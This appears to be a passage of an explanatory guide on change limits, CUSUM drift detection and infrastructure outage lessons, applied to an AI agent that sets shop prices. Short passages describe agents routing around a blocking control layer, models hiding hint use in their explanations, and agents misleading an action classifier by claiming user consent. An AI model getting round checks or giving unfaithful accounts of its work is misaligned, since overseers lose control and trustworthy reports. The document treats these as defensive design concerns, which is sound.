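Huang and colleagues measured how much this matters by checking the detector's results against official release dates. On the days of US central bank meetings, all 126 detections were real. On the first Friday of each month, when the jobs report usually comes out, 11 of 122 detections were false. The third set of dates, chosen to find the monthly inflation report, ran from the sixth to the sixteenth business day of each month, and 487 of its 596 detections were false. Anyone who had tested the detector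 only on the first two sets would have expected about 95% of detections in the third to be real, but only 18% were. The shop would make the same mistake if it tested a limit only on nights when it knows something went wrong.

A rule for the whole batch requires far fewer decisions. The shop could keep holding back single prices that exceed the limit, and stop the run only when there are unusually many. The cut-off of ten suggested earlier, for nights with 400 changes, would now stop more than half of all runs by chance. Stopping only when more than 20 prices exceed the limit would halt about one run in 630 nights if prices moved independently. They don't, so the shop should count the prices that exceeded the limit on each past night and set the cut-off at a quantile of those counts. A year of records covers only 365 nights, which is too few to estimate anything much rarer than a once-a-year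 event.

The shop can also check one number per supplier, such as the median price change. With 40 suppliers and the same 0.1% false-alarm rate, it would get one false alarm every 25 nights on average. A single misread kettle price has little effect on the median, but an error across a supplier's whole file shifts it, even if every price change is within the step limit.

### Slow drift

Suppose the agent raises the kettle's price by 5% every day. Each rise is well within a 10% step limit, but 1.05^30 is 4.3, so after 30 days the €24.90 kettle costs €107.62. If the price rose by the full 10% every day, it would reach about €434, roughly 17 times the starting price.

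A cumulative limit catches this drift. If a price rises by a share *g* each night and the limit on the total rise is *R*, the limit stops the rise on the first night *n* for which (1 + *g*)^*n* > 1 + *R*. A limit of 25% in 30 days stops a drift of 5% a night on the fifth night.

The CUSUM statistic, short for cumulative sum, instead adds up the changes as they come:

`S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)`

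The sum starts at zero. Each night the program adds that night's percentage change, *x_t*, and subtracts a small allowance, *k*, for ordinary movement. If the sum falls below zero, the program resets it to zero, so a long quiet period can't leave a negative total that would hide a later rise. The program raises an alarm when the sum goes above a threshold, *h*. A second sum, with the sign of *x_t* reversed, detects falls.

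With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 10, both in percentage points, the 5% drift adds 4.5 to the sum each night. The sum goes from 4.5 to 9.0 to 13.5 and sets off the alarm on the third night. A single correct rise of 10%, the most the step limit permits, takes the sum from zero to 9.5, which is too low to set off the alarm. If the price then stays the same, the sum returns to zero after 19 nights.

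| Nightly rise | Kettle after 30 nights if nothing stops it | Step limit of 10% | Cumulative limit of 25% in 30 days | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €107.62 | Misses it | Stops it on night 5 | Alarm on night 3 |
| 1% | €33.56 | Misses it | Stops it on night 23 | Alarm on night 21 |
| 0.7% | €30.70 | Misses it | Misses it | Alarm on night 51 |
| 0.4% | €28.07 | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

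The cumulative limit never catches the 0.7% drift because its baseline rises with the price. The price rises only 23% in any 30 nights, but almost 13-fold in a year. CUSUM also misses steady drift below its allowance. A drift of 0.4% a night never raises the sum above zero, yet it takes the kettle to about €107 in a year. Catching that drift requires a baseline that doesn't move automatically, such as the last price a person confirmed.

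NIST's rule of thumb for CUSUM is to set the allowance to half the shift to be detected and the threshold to four or five σ. For bell-shaped data, with an allowance of half a σ and a threshold of 5σ, its table gives an average of one false alarm per 930 readings and a delay of about ten readings before CUSUM detects a lasting shift of one σ. A plain 3σ limit gives a false alarm every 371 readings on average and takes 44 readings to detect the same shift. The plain limit is faster for a shift of 4σ, taking 1.2 readings while CUSUM takes 2.0. It makes sense to run both, since the plain limit is good at detecting jumps and CUSUM is good at detecting drift.

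Even with CUSUM, a large catalogue can produce many false alarms. At one false alarm per 930 readings, running a separate sum for each of 10,000 products would produce about 11 a night. Running one for each of 40 suppliers, based on the supplier's median change, would produce one every 23 nights and still detect a surcharge that the agent keeps adding to most of a supplier's products.

A large change made in small steps looks the same as drift. If the step limit blocks a rise from €24.90 to €40, an agent that keeps trying can get there in five rises of 10%. The cumulative limit would stop the third rise, and CUSUM would raise an alarm at the second. But a shop that spreads a supplier's steep increase over five nights, to soften it for customers, produces the same five prices. The checks can't distinguish these cases without a reason for the rises from outside the price series.

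### Limits learned from past runs

Companies with thousands of data pipelines can't set every limit by hand. Google built a system to validate data for machine learning. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) justify it on the grounds that errors in input data can cancel out any gains from better algorithms. According to ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper*, hundreds of Google's product teams used the system to monitor several petabytes of data a day. In the public version of the tool, an engineer can, for example, limit how much any payment type's share of all payments differs between two batches, but still has to choose the limit, such as one percentage point.

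Amazon's Deequ system bases some limits on past data. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the program keeps a running mean of the number of records per batch. It issues a warning when a new batch's count is more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, and an error when it is more than 4. Teams at Amazon can halt a pipeline when such an anomaly appears.

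Deequ also suggests rules from a sample of the data. Schelter and colleagues ran it on 10% of a set of Twitter accounts and tested its suggestions on the rest. Most held, but a rule that no two accounts may have posted the same number of messages failed, though it had looked true in the sample. A pipeline that enforced this rule automatically would have stopped on good data, so Amazon leaves the choice of rules to a person. Schelter and colleagues also demonstrate the anomaly detection on Reddit data, but they don't measure how many alarms were false or how many problems it missed.

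*Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built at Microsoft that takes a target false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%, and sets the limits automatically. For each column of data, it calculates statistics from past runs, such as the number of rows, the average and the share of missing values. It then generates many possible limits on each statistic, from tight to loose, and uses Chebyshev's inequality or a tighter related bound to calculate the highest false-alarm rate each could have. If the share of filled-in values averages 90% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a limit of 85% to 95% has a false-alarm rate of at most 4%, and a limit of 80% to 100% has a rate of at most 1%.

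To judge which limits are useful, the program damages a copy of the data in 60 ways, for example by multiplying numbers by ten, blanking out values or deleting half the rows. It then searches for the set of limits that catches the most errors while keeping the sum of their false-alarm rates at or below the target. The set's true false-alarm rate can't exceed this sum, even when the limits aren't independent, because the sum counts overlapping false alarms more than once.

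Tu and colleagues tested the system on 2,000 columns from Microsoft's production pipelines, following each over 60 runs. They measured precision by counting alarms on 60,000 real batches, which they assumed were correct after inspecting 100 of the columns by hand. They measured recall, the share of errors caught, by running 40,000 tests in which they replaced the next batch with a similar column from elsewhere. The system had the best combination of precision and recall among more than 20 methods. Deequ and Google's tool had high precision but low recall, because their standard settings don't adapt to each pipeline. The system's actual false-alarm rate stayed below the target.

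These results are good for batches but carry over only partly to the shop. The swapped columns were a stand-in for real errors, and the study included only three real incidents, which engineers pointed out and the system caught. The hardest numerical errors to detect were occasional wrong or missing digits, because they barely change a column's statistics. A misread figure for a kettle is that sort of error, so the shop would still need its step limit. The guarantee also depends on a mean and a σ estimated from perhaps 30 runs, which may not include a promotion if the shop runs one every two months.

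A system that learns its limits from history can also learn to accept drift. When a statistic has a trend, Tu and colleagues' system looks at the differences between runs instead. This suits a website whose traffic grows steadily, but after 30 nights of an accidental 1% surcharge, another 1% rise matches the history, and the first night without a surcharge would look like the anomaly. NIST warns that changing limits frequently defeats their purpose and recommends changing them only for a good reason, such as a known change in the process.

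A newer approach is to learn from what happens after an alarm. *PrismaDV* (2026) describes a system that generates data checks for a particular task. If a check fails but the task then succeeds on the same data, the system counts the alarm as definitely false. If the task fails too, it counts the alarm as a plausible detection. This works for tasks that fail on bad data, but the shop's checkout processes an order for a kettle at €2.49 as smoothly as one at €24.90, so a completed sale is no evidence that the price was right. A match with the supplier's invoice would be much better evidence.

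Feedback from people can loosen the limits too far. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of sets of detection rules, reports that the exceptions people add to silence false alarms accumulate and persist. If the shop raises a limit after a false alarm, it should probably give the higher limit an expiry date.

### Different responses at different distances

An alarm can trigger a graded response instead of stopping the work. Anthropic's course material on running Claude without supervision describes a plain script that reads one measurement every hour, such as the share of website requests that end in a server error, and compares it with the past 30 days. When a reading is more than 1σ above the mean, the script only logs it. Above 2σ, it starts Claude with read-only tools to diagnose the problem. Above 3σ, Claude may act, but only by opening a pull request (a code change proposed for review)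 or by starting a procedure that people approved in advance, such as undoing the latest release.

Anthropic explains that the tiers follow from the expected number of false alarms. If the 720 hourly readings in a month follow a bell curve, random variation will push about 114 of them past 1σ, 16 past 2σ and one past 3σ. Even the top tier will go off by accident about once a month, so the actions Claude may take there have to be safe when nothing is wrong. A server-error rate is often skewed and tends to stay high for several hours at a time, so the real number of false alarms may well be higher.

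The script also checks for drift, using rules that Western Electric published for its factories in 1956. Eight readings in a row above the mean, or four of the last five above 1σ, count as a 2σ alarm. NIST warns that adding the full set of Western Electric rules to a 3σ limit raises the false alarm rate from one in 371 readings to about one in 92. Anthropic uses only some of the rules, and the extra false alarms do little harm because a drift alarm only starts a diagnosis.

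This design suits a handful of measurements. If the shop applied it to each of 10,000 nightly price changes, about 228 would exceed 2σ by chance, and Claude would have to diagnose them all each night. The shop could instead apply the same tiers to its 40 supplier medians.

### What false alarms and misses cost

The right limit depends on what each kind of mistake costs. For any limit, the expected cost per night is

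`cost = false alarms × cost of one + missed errors × cost of one`

Suppose the agent at the shop with 400 changes a night gets one price wrong every five nights, and a missed error costs €400 on average. A false alarm that holds back one price costs €5, mostly for somebody's time. In tests with inserted errors, a 12% limit misses 15% of the errors, a 20% limit misses 25% and a 35% limit misses 35%.

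| Step limit | False alarms a night | Missed errors a night | Cost if an alarm holds one price | Cost if an alarm stops the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 4 | 0.03 | €32 | €307 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.05 | €28 | €260 |
| 35% | 0.4 | 0.07 | €30 | €127 |

If an alarm holds back only the price that triggered it, the three limits cost almost the same, so the choice matters little. The last column shows the costs if any alarm stops the whole run and a needless stop costs €300 because 400 prices go out of date. The shop pays this at most once a night, so the calculation uses the chance of at least one false alarm, which is 98% at the 12% limit and 33% at the 35% limit. The loosest limit is then by far the cheapest. A shop that can only stop the whole run should therefore tolerate more errors in single prices than one that can hold back prices separately.

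The same costs determine how reliable an alarm must be to be worth acting on. If *p* is the chance that a flagged price is wrong, acting on the alarm saves money on average when *p* is greater than the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a missed error. For holding one price, the threshold is 5/405, or 1.2%, so the shop should hold the price even if 98 alarms in 100 are false. For stopping the whole run over one suspect price, it is 300/700, or 43%. The precision in the larger example, one in six, is high enough to justify holding a price but too low to justify stopping the run.

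An average cost can hide how much the shop could lose in a single night. The kettle at €2.49 cost the shop €6,723, and a wrong file for the whole catalogue could cost far more than a small business can absorb. To guard against errors of that size, the shop should set a tighter batch limit than average costs alone would justify, and pay for the occasional needless stop.

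## What change limits have achieved in large computer systems

Google has published five years of outage figures for a system that limits the changes its automation can make to its datacenter networks. *CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, whose name stands for "containment and prevention architecture". At least 58% of the outages in these networks since 2018 came from management operations, such as upgrades, repairs and new configurations. Engineers already knew the practices that would have prevented many of these outages, but dozens of teams wrote the automation, and safety depended on every team following those practices every time.

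### A layer that every change must pass

CAPA has three layers. The top layer is the automation, which plans the work but has no direct access to the network. The bottom layer is the network, meaning the switches and the programs that control them. The middle layer is a thin regulation layer, a small number of services that alone have access to the network's management interfaces. Programs query Google's constraint service before they act, whereas CAPA's regulation layer makes the change itself, so a program can't skip the check.

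Suppose a program needs to reconfigure some of the equipment that links a datacenter to the outside world. It must first request that the regulation layer "drain" the equipment, or move its traffic elsewhere. The layer checks the program's permissions, the rate limits and the health of the network, then moves the traffic gradually. If the network's health gets worse partway through, the layer can move the traffic back. The program can send its new configuration only after the drain is complete, so a faulty configuration breaks equipment that no customer is using. Google makes a few exceptions, for example for single switches at the top of a rack, because many racks have only one and draining it would mean emptying all the machines below.

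Switches belong to blocks, blocks to clusters, clusters to zones, and zones to regions, and a request has to satisfy the rate limits at every level. With only a limit of one block per cluster, a program could work on one block in every cluster in the world at once, and with only a worldwide limit, it could do all its permitted work in a single cluster. Each cluster also has four groups of equipment at its border, and Google can require 15 minutes between operations on them. With that delay, a faulty change needs 45 minutes to reach the fourth group.

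CAPA also protects a minimum level of capacity. Most parts of the network have four independent groups of equipment, and three can carry the traffic, so programs may take 25% out of service. If one program is already using that spare capacity, the next has to wait. Every other loss of capacity counts too, including hardware failures, so planned work also waits when equipment breaks. Because the rule sets a minimum for the state of the system and has no baseline, it isn't strictly a change limit. Liu and colleagues have found no other health rule that applies to all operations.

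### Three faults that CAPA contained

Google keeps a model of how each network should look, and automation continually changes the real networks to match. A bug once altered the model for every cluster in the world. The automation followed the altered model and launched a huge number of operations to reconfigure all the switches. The rate limits let only a few through, and those few caused no congestion because the traffic had already moved elsewhere. The rest formed an unusual backlog, which triggered an alarm in CAPA. CAPA could not detect that the model was wrong, but the limits gave people time to find out. A price agent that correctly copies a wrong number from a scan has the same problem as this automation.

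Another program was supposed to retire the switches in one block, but a bug extended the order to several blocks. Several planning systems passed the order on. The regulation layer rejected it because some of the switches were still carrying traffic. This check did not require an estimate of how many switches Google retires on a normal day.

The protected minimum stopped a fault that two programs produced together. The program that sends out configurations skips switches under repair. While Google was moving its repair records to a new format, this program misread them and also skipped healthy switches, leaving their configurations outdated. Later, another program began upgrading the switches' software, and the switches with outdated configurations crashed. Neither program had exceeded a rate limit, but the regulation layer halted the upgrade when capacity fell below the minimum.

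### Slow wrecks

Some kind of rate limit was in place during most of the outages that Liu and colleagues studied, but these limits often failed to prevent what they call a "slow wreck", in which a service gets steadily worse while each step stays within the rules.

Suppose a datacenter has 100 switches and needs 75 of them. The limit allows two upgrades an hour, and every upgraded switch quietly stops working. The upgrades never exceed the limit, yet after 13 hours 26 switches are down and the network is overloaded. The rate limit only delays the overload. A floor of 75 working switches would stop the upgrade at 25 failures, just as a cumulative limit stops the kettle's price from rising 1% every night.

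Stopping at a failure threshold doesn't always help either. Meta (2024) divides each update of its network devices into phases and halts if more than a set share of the devices in a phase, such as 5%, fail their health checks. If 4% fail in every phase, the update never halts and leaves 4% of all devices broken. Meta also monitors whole datacenters and regions and pauses updates in any that become unhealthy, which can catch damage that the device checks miss.

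One slow wreck at Google began with a new type of operation. Switches are supposed to signal when a change requires them to reboot. They didn't do so after the new operation, and a gradual rollout left more and more of them unhealthy. The control software treated the lack of signals from these switches as a communication fault and stopped updating routes, which also made recovery harder. CAPA now requires a drain before this kind of change. With that rule in place, the protected minimum would have stopped the rollout.

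A floor works only if the system measures the right thing. In another case, a program sent new settings to the network's controllers but not to its switches, which then divided traffic equally between fast and slow links until the slow ones filled up. CAPA was monitoring capacity, but its calculation didn't account for equal division over unequal links. Nobody noticed the problem until the program had reached enough of the network to cause packet loss.

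A faulty change can also disable the monitoring that would reveal it. Google once had an error in a floor plan that assigned new machine racks to the wrong datacenter. As a result, a program treated existing switches as having moved and deleted them from the model, intending to add them back at their new locations. Before it did, a different program responded to the deletions by decommissioning a large number of live switches. The test programs that measure packet loss ran on machines below those switches, and the monitoring system shut them down too, so it detected no packet loss. Liu and colleagues conclude that a rate limit on the configuration changes wouldn't have stopped the damage, because the limit relied on the same health signal. Checking each switch for live traffic before removing it would have stopped the damage. In the shop, an agent that deletes the kettle might also delete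 the test of the kettle's page, so the shop should treat a missing test result as a failure.

Staged limits fail in a similar way when a fault takes longer to appear than the pause between stages. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe an outage of Microsoft's content delivery service on 29 October 2025. Customers' configuration changes went out in stages, each with a health check, and typically reached the whole world in five to ten minutes. One faulty configuration passed every check because the crash came later, when a background task cleaned up old data. Microsoft has since made the servers finish this processing before they report success, and initially slowed the rollout to about 45 minutes.

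### How much of the improvement came from the limits

Liu and colleagues count an incident when a management operation causes a cluster network to lose at least 5% of its test packets for at least five minutes. They divide each year's total by the number of switches in the fleet and report the resulting rate relative to 2018's.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1.00 | 2.36 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
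| Total duration | 1.00 | 5.96 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Between 2018 and 2022, incidents fell by 73% and their total duration by 82%. Google didn't run a randomised trial, because customers wouldn't have accepted one and severe outages are so rare that a trial would have taken years. Liu and colleagues credit CAPA with most of the improvement because it was Google's main investment in reliability over the period.

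One outage in June 2019 accounts for 73% of the cumulative duration. According to Google Cloud (2019), a bug in a maintenance program stopped the network's control software in several locations at once, and parts of the United States lost service for about four hours. The 82% figure compares 2018 with 2022, so this outage doesn't inflate it, but a similar outage in 2022 would have wiped out the improvement. If the 73% refers to all five years, the 2019 total without this outage is roughly a third of the 2018 total. Much of the fall would then have happened by 2019, which seems early for a system that Google introduced in stages over several years.

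After the 2019 outage, Google also planned to have the control software save its configuration so that engineers wouldn't have to rebuild it. Google expected this to cut recovery time about tenfold, which would shorten outages without limiting any change.

Liu and colleagues also reviewed every outage triggered by a management operation from 2018 to 2022, including many from before CAPA, and judged which mechanisms had helped or would have helped. More than one mechanism can apply to the same outage.

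| Mechanism | Share of outages it would prevent or reduce |
|---|---|
| Rate limiting, with monitoring and stopping | 74% |
| Protected minimum of capacity | 47% |
| Fixed backup routes to the outside network | 21% |
| Keeping faults inside one part of the network | 11% |
| At least one of these | 84% |

These percentages could come from as few as 19 outages, with rate limiting relevant to 14 and at least one mechanism relevant to 16. If the set was that small, judging one outage differently would move a figure by about five percentage points. CAPA's designers made the judgements themselves, knowing what had gone wrong each time. Their judgements have some support, because Google requires engineers to recreate an outage's conditions in a test environment and confirm that the new protections work. The 74% is for rate limiting combined with monitoring and an automatic stop. The figure for rate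 limiting alone would be much lower, since most of these outages happened despite some rate limiting.

The study doesn't count the correct operations that CAPA delayed, so nobody outside Google can work out whether its limits are too tight. CAPA can block a program until a person intervenes, and one stuck program can hold up others. A cluster network needs a hardware repair every 35 minutes on average, so even short delays could add up. The argument for combining limits, drains and a protected minimum is still strong, because the individual cases show how each one stopped damage, but the size of the benefit is much less certain.

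### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 involved a 200-feature maximum, which the company had set because its software reserved memory for the features in advance. The maximum was reasonable, but the software caused harm by crashing when a file exceeded it instead of continuing to use the last good file.

Cloudflare was introducing the database change behind the fault gradually, but this did little good because a query rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent the result to the whole network. Every machine received a bad file if the query ran on an updated part of the database, and a good one otherwise. The network alternately failed and recovered, which led engineers to suspect an attack. An automatic test detected the problem within three minutes of the first errors, but the correct file didn't go out until about three hours later. The company needed to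 limit both the file's growth and the number of machines that could receive a new file before a person or program checked the results.

Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes gradually and stops if the network's health gets worse. Software that can't read a new file keeps the old one or, if there is none, lets traffic through without the bot check. The company expects the same fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

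The work on these reforms caused another outage. Tuber and Trumic's *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* describes a new clean-up program that was meant to replace a risky manual task. The program was supposed to fetch only the blocks of internet addresses awaiting deletion, but its request left a value empty, and the server returned all 4,306 blocks that customers had brought to Cloudflare. The program withdrew about 1,100 of them in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. Restoring them all took more than four hours. At about 22 withdrawals a minute, a batch limit of 1% of the blocks would have stopped the program after two minutes. Checking the number of blocks first could have stopped it before it withdrew any. Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker, which automatically stops changes that are too fast or too broad.

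### AWS, October 2025

The AWS outage began when a clean-up program emptied the address record for the DynamoDB database service. The deletion also left the automation unable to apply any new plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand, which took more than two and a half hours. A floor like CAPA's would suit this case well, such as a rule that the record must always have at least one address. Such a rule works without knowing which plan is newest, which is what the automation got wrong.

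A missing limit then prolonged the trouble in EC2, Amazon's service for renting servers. According to AWS, each physical server has to renew a lease with a management program before it can accept new customers. Many leases ran out during the DynamoDB outage. When the database returned, the management program started so many renewals at once that they timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. It made no progress until engineers restricted new work and restarted some of its machines. A concurrency limit would probably have helped by letting the program finish a small batch of renewals before starting more. Because of the emergency restrictions, customers kept receiving "request limit exceeded" errors for hours.

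Later that morning, new servers entered service before their network settings had reached them, so they failed one health check and passed the next. The health-check system became overloaded, and its automatic response took healthy capacity away from some customers. Engineers turned that response off at 9:36, almost ten hours after the outage began. AWS is now adding a change limit to this safety mechanism, which it calls a velocity control. It limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

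### When the limit causes the outage

A limit can do harm if software crashes when the limit is exceeded, as Cloudflare's did, or if all the delayed work is released at once. Microsoft's *Azure status history* reports an outage on 30 September 2026 that affected networking services in 33 regions. A temporary restriction had paused updates to a group of network gateways. When it expired, many updates resumed within a short time, and the restarting gateways all requested their configurations. An earlier change had made each request slower to process, so the surge overwhelmed the system that answered them. Microsoft is changing its process so that paused updates resume in stages. The shop needs the same precaution. If it holds back 400 changes a night for a week, it shouldn't release all 2,800 the next morning without checks.

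Wrong measurements can also make a limit harmful. In December 2020, an automated system at Google cut the resources available to the service that identifies users, causing a widespread outage. SecurityWeek quotes Google's explanation that parts of an old quota system were reporting the service's usage as zero. The error stayed hidden until a grace period expired. Google had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but they didn't cover a reported usage of zero.

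The code that enforces a limit may also have bugs. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on a June 2025 outage that began in new code for checking quotas. Google had released the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, so the gradual release never tested it. The shop should therefore test its price check with zeros, missing values and oversized files before relying on it overnight.

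People sometimes bypass a limit that is working. Microsoft's protection system blocked faulty data in early October 2025, but an engineering team then bypassed the system during a manual clean-up. According to Tiwari and colleagues, the resulting outage reduced availability by about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa. Microsoft now requires clean-up work to pass through the same stages and health checks as any other change.

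### What carries over to AI agents

CAPA's regulation layer controls where a configuration goes, how fast, and whether the equipment is carrying traffic. The teams that write the network's software decide what the configuration contains. The layer doesn't need to interpret the contents, so it should work equally well if a language model wrote them. The shop can also use nested limits on changes to each product, each supplier and the whole catalogue.

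The biggest difference is that Google's automation repeats known operations. The regulation layer offers a short list of them, such as draining a link or restarting a server, and engineers can work out beforehand what each one affects. An AI agent with a general database login can combine commands in ways that nobody has classified. It may also make a kind of change that has no past records, so nobody can base a limit on the usual size of such changes. A floor on the state of the system is more useful here because it applies however the agent caused the loss. For example, the shop could require that at least 98% of its products remain on sale.

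Operators can also make agents more like Google's automation by giving them a short list of permitted actions. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and cloud services, recommends dividing the list into low-risk actions, which have a well-tested rollback procedure, and high-risk ones, such as permanent configuration changes. The survey covers two studies of agents in restricted test environments and concludes that neither supports broad autonomy on live systems.

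Ordinary automation waits when CAPA blocks it, but an AI agent may look for another way to reach its goal, such as a different command or a second account. The regulation layer's exclusive access therefore matters even more with agents.

Draining is harder to copy. A network has spare equipment that can take over the traffic, but the shop has only one current price for a kettle. It could take the kettle off sale while it checks a large price change, but it would lose some orders.

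Agents can also cause damage gradually. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents that manage infrastructure, warns that individually plausible actions can add up to a service failure or a data leak. Early evidence suggests that a control layer helps with single actions. *Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested one that checks agents' proposed actions, such as price offers and refunds, against rules about roles, policy and costs. Unsafe actions fell from 88% to 0%, and valid successes rose from 12% to 96%, partly because the layer can revise a proposal as well as block it. These effects are much larger than Google's, but the researchers had written the relevant rules before the tests, and an agent on a live system may cause damage that no rule covers.

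## Stated reasons and exceptions

Some correct changes are larger than any sensible limit, such as those made when a supplier's costs jump, a promotion ends, or someone fixes an old mistake. The shop needs a way to let these through, usually a stated reason, which is a recorded justification for exceeding the limit. How much the limit still protects the shop depends on what the program accepts as a reason.

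### What may count as a reason

The weakest kind of stated reason is free text from the agent. A simple program can check that the field isn't empty, but not whether a reason such as "supplier increase" is true.

A reference to an event is better, because code can look it up. For example, the agent gives the number of a supplier's price notice, and the program checks that the notice exists, is recent and covers the kettle. The program should also check the amount, or it will accept a notice of a 3% rise as grounds for a 300% rise.

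A check against a second data source doesn't rely on the agent's explanation. The program compares the new price with a figure that reached the shop by another route, such as the unit cost on the latest invoice. The two sources have to be independent, because an agent that reads both the price list and the invoice from scans may misread them in the same way.

Approval by another party, usually a person, is in principle the strongest check because a person can notice problems that no rule covers, but a tired person who approves everything offers less protection than an invoice match.

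The agent must not be able to create its own evidence. For example, an agent that can file supplier notices can use them to justify any price.

### A 300% rise explained as "supplier increase"

The shop buys its kettle for €15 and sells it for €24.90. One night the agent proposes raising the price to €99.60, an increase of 300%. The supplier's new list gives the price of a carton of four, €60, and the agent mistakes this for the price of one kettle.

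If a free-text reason is enough, the agent writes "supplier increase" and the kettle goes on sale at €99.60. The agent isn't lying, since the figure on the list did rise from €15 to €60. A reference to the price list would also pass, because the list is genuine and recent and contains the €60 figure.

The latest invoice shows 40 kettles for €600, or €15 each. Suppose the program grants an exception only if the price and the cost have risen by about the same factor:

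`|new price / old price − new cost / old cost| ≤ 0.05`

The price ratio is 4 and the cost ratio is 1, so the program holds the change. If the invoice had been €2,400, both ratios would be 4 and the program would accept the new price.

This check would repeat the agent's error if the invoice listed the delivery as ten cartons at €60, so the program has to convert the units first. Invoices also tend to arrive with the goods or later, so a genuine increase that starts tomorrow may not have one yet. Someone then has to review the increase, because the program has nothing to compare the price with.

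### Does asking for a reason improve oversight?

People who want agents to give reasons usually argue that doing so makes the agent check its work, leaves a record, and helps reviewers decide which changes to examine first.

If the program requires a reason only after a price has exceeded the limit, the requirement probably doesn't make the agent check anything. By then the agent has chosen the price and needs only a sentence that will get it through. The shop would do better to require a reason with every price, before the agent knows which ones are over the limit. The effort of typing a reason slightly deters a person, but an agent can write one with almost no effort.

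A record of exceptions is useful even if the agent's stated reasons are poor, because it shows when each exception happened and how the agent justified it. The record helps identify the cause of an error only if the stated reason is the actual reason for the change.

A stated reason helps separate correct changes from wrong ones only if it is more common among the correct ones. In the earlier example with a 20% limit, the shop holds 1.6 correct changes and 0.15 wrong ones on an average night, so about one in twelve is wrong. If the agent writes "supplier increase" for 70% of both, about one in twelve of the changes with that reason is still wrong. Suppose instead that invoices support 90% of the correct changes and 2% of the wrong ones. If the program releases every change that has a matching invoice, only about nine a month remain for a person to review, and nearly half of those are real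 errors. The program would wrongly release about one price a year.

### How well models explain what they did

Researchers often test a model's explanations by planting a hint and checking whether the model acknowledges using it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered the questions once without hints and again with hints towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. A judge model found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across the 12 models. The rate was only 35.5% when the hint was a claim that the model had previously given the hinted answer. An agent that can see its own earlier prices may likewise be influenced by them without acknowledging it.

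These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a shop's log might keep only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the answers for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in another 11.8% they appeared in neither. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned the hint, although the words appeared in its reasoning 93% of the time.

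The exact percentages are not very reliable. A word like "source" or "pattern" can appear in a model's reasoning for other reasons, and the prompts asked the models only to pick an answer, not to list their influences. The results also depend on the method. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases, whereas an earlier study with less explicit hints found 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A form that asks which document and line a price came from would probably get fuller answers than these prompts did.

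There is also some evidence that models' explanations can be faithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that models trained to reason are more faithful than others, though far from perfect. This is only slightly reassuring for the shop, because copying a price from a list needs very little reasoning.

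*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) compares models' reasoning, announced decisions and actual moves in poker. The models nearly always made the move they announced, with mismatches in 0.7% of decisions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When a program extracted the decision from free text instead of a labelled line, the apparent mismatch was 22% to 26% for the two models where this was possible. Most of those mismatches were extraction errors, because a player's reasoning also mentions moves that it rejects. A shop that searches explanations for "supplier increase" could similarly accept "this is not a supplier increase".

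The link between the reasoning and the decision was weaker. Wang had Haiku write its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed, its rule and its decision on separate lines. Haiku often broke the rule it had just written, almost always by playing too cautiously. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Code can find such contradictions by comparing the lines, without having to work out the best move.

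The shop could ask its agent to state the old cost, new cost, pack size and new price in the same way, and have a program redo the arithmetic. The program should treat a missing line as a refusal, since DeepSeek-Reasoner supplied the labelled decision in only 62% of its responses. This check would not catch the €99.60 kettle, because the agent calculated correctly from a wrong cost (€24.90 × 60/15 = €99.60). Wrong inputs also accounted for 38% of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify.

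In Claude Code, a classifier allows or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that the agent can't cause a bad decision by, for instance, claiming that the user has already agreed. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's instructions when its input included the agent's messages and tool output. Similarly, the shop should not use the agent's reasoning to decide whether to release a price, but it should keep that reasoning for whoever investigates a mistake the next day.

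### What happened when hospitals asked doctors for reasons

Hospitals have used a similar design with doctors for years. When a doctor orders two drugs that interact badly, the computer shows an alert, which the doctor can often override by choosing or typing a reason.

The reasons given for overrides are often worthless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals, where doctors overrode 95% of alerts. The most common reason, at 43%, was "physician approved override", which only repeats that a doctor overrode the alert. In another 38%, the doctor selected no reason. Doctors typed an explanation 13,461 times, and 68% of these entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh". Yet two pharmacists reviewed a sample of 307 overrides and judged 79% appropriate.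 Many of these doctors apparently made sensible decisions and saw no point in explaining them.

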